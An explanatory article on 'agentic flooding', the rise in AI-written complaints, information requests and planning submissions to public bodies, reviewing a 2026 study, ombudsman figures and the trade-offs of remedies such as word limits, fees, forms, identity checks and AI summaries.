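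Many of the people who most need the advice may not see it or know how to follow it. A specialist in information requests points out in Rosenbaum's *Asking for more* that a good prompt can prevent much of the repetition. But he thinks people who make requests only because AI has shown them how probably couldn't write one.

The Planning Advisory Service, which supports English councils, has written advice for chatbots. Councils can adapt the advice in its *Guidelines for AI Platforms Generating Planning Representations* and put it on their planning websites for AI systems to read. The advice is meant to direct users to the relevant parts of the local plan. Residents wouldn't have to read it themselves, but it would help them only if their chatbot visited the council's website and followed the advice.

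### "Agentic flooding"

*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) is the broadest study of this problem. It defines "agentic flooding" as a surge in the number or complexity of requests to a government service, caused by AI agents, that substantially strains the service. Its definition of agents includes ordinary chatbots that can search the web.

People dealing with government have to learn what they are entitled to, complete the paperwork and put up with the frustration, and AI can reduce all three burdens. In the researchers' simplest model, people submit a request when the benefit they expect outweighs the effort of making it. Someone who expects £30 in compensation might not spend three hours writing a letter, but might well spend five minutes with a chatbot.

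Demand can rise in this way without AI. After Boston introduced an app for requesting city services, reports went up by 33%. Such increases are difficult for many services because they have only enough staff and money for the people who used to get through the paperwork.

The researchers used language models to search for affected services in 12 countries and checked the results by hand. They kept 84 of 2,288 candidates. Each needed a plausible way for AI to reduce the effort, evidence that demand had changed, and a public body or reputable outside source that blamed AI. The British examples include online money claims and consultations on local plans.

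In 87% of cases, people used AI to write text with little effort and submitted it themselves. The researchers found no sign yet of AI agents working through government websites on their own. Requests became longer or more complex in 90% of cases, and their number rose in 60%. Some submissions to German social courts ran to more than 4,000 pages.

The 84 cases are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because each was included only if someone blamed AI. The researchers argue that if AI were not the cause, officials in many countries would have had to make the same mistake independently. But officials and journalists read one another's claims, and an overstretched office may find it easier to blame chatbots than its own service. Only 25 of the cases have figures over time, and in some of those the surge began before ChatGPT. The researchers accept that they cannot measure how common flooding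 is or how much of it AI causes.

Schmitz and colleagues describe the effects of AI-generated communications on public services as moderate so far, and think an acute breakdown is unlikely. They worry mainly that governments will protect themselves with fees and other obstacles, because those are the quickest measures to introduce, and so make services harder to reach for people who need them. Local Government Lawyer's coverage of their research, *Researchers warn of "agentic flooding" of public services with AI generated communications*, however, says that public authorities will soon run out of capacity unless they act quickly.

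### Complaints that people used not to make

More complaints are not necessarily bad. If a formal letter used to take an evening to write, many people with good reasons to complain probably gave up, and councils could mistake their silence for satisfaction. The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman's *Annual report 2025 to 2026* reports record demand but calls complaints "a rich source of intelligence", because they can reveal failures that affect many other people.

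Some of the figures support this view. The ombudsman for English councils upheld 3,707 of the 4,335 complaints it investigated in 2025–26, or 86%, according to another Local Government Lawyer report. The Scottish ombudsman fully or partly upheld 81% of complaints at the investigation stage, according to its *Statistics 2025-26*.

Those shares cover only the complaints that ombudsmen chose to investigate, so they make complaints in general look stronger than they are. The English ombudsman upheld about 17% of the 22,006 cases it decided. Not all of the rest were baseless, because an ombudsman also turns people away if they have not yet given the council a chance to respond. The figures do not separate AI-written complaints from others, so they cannot show whether easier writing has brought in mostly good or mostly bad complaints.

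Drivers won around 45% of parking appeals, and in more than half of those wins the council did not contest the appeal. In these cases, over 9,700 in total, the driver only had to object. Other drivers with equally good grounds presumably paid because an appeal seemed too much trouble. A chatbot could help them even if its legal arguments were poor.

### Whom each remedy would exclude

Public bodies want to spend less time on bad submissions without missing the valid complaints they contain. According to Song, some have introduced word limits or fixed templates for complaints, and Wiltshire Council is considering using AI to summarise long emails.

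| Remedy | What it reduces | Who could lose out |
|---|---|---|
| Word limit | Length | People with long or complicated problems |
| Fixed form | Length and confusion | People whose problem does not fit the questions, or who struggle with forms |
| Fee | Number of submissions | People with little money |
| Limit per person | Number of submissions | People with several real problems, or without the required ID |
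| AI summary | Reading time | People whose main point the summary omits |

A word limit directly addresses staff's main complaint. It should do little harm in a dispute over a parking space but, like a court's page limit, it could lead a family describing two years of failed care to leave out the most important events. *Addressing the challenge of AI-generated complaints*, by the law firm CMS, suggests that organizations consider "reasonable" limits suited to their circumstances, which leaves room for exceptions.

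A complaint form can have fields for the date, the place, what went wrong and what the person wants done. For most complaints this seems better than a word limit, because the fields help people include what staff need. But a council would still have to take complaints by phone or letter from people who cannot use the form. It also cannot insist on a form for information requests, since any written request that meets the Act's basic conditions is valid.

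Fees would reduce the number of complaints and requests fastest. Australia has considered bringing them back for information requests after a wave of AI-written ones. But a £10 fee deters a person on benefits more than a company that requests records for commercial use, and it does not reduce the length of the letters people send. Refunding the fee for successful complaints, as people suggested for curl's security reports, would not help those who cannot afford to pay it first. Many governments cannot legally charge people to apply for welfare. British bodies can charge for copying and postage on most information requests, but not for staff time.

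Schmitz and colleagues prefer digital identity checks, which would let a service limit how many requests each person makes and fill in details it already holds. These checks would help against someone who sends hundreds of requests, but would do less about overly long ones, which were a problem in far more of their cases than organized campaigns were.

AI summaries don't prevent anyone from submitting a response, and they can be very fast. Greater Cambridge's planning service tested software called PlanAI on 320 responses to three consultations. The software summarized all the responses and produced an overall report for each consultation in 16 minutes, according to Local Government Lawyer's *New AI planning tool summarised thousands of public consultation pages in minutes*. Planners had taken over 60 hours to log and summarize the same responses, but the fairer comparison is with the about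 18 hours they spent writing summaries, or three and a half minutes per response.

Software that summarises a long complaint may leave out a grievance that appears only on page 31. If summaries omitted the main grievance in 1% of complaints, an ombudsman who received 27,625 complaints a year would miss it in about 276 of them, and the people who complained would not know why. Staff could catch these mistakes by reading the originals, but then the summaries would save them little time.

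The resident can check a summary much more quickly because they already know what went wrong. Checking one paragraph should take them about a minute. A council could include the summary in its acknowledgment and ask whether it covers the complaint. If the resident objects or does not reply, staff could then read the whole letter.
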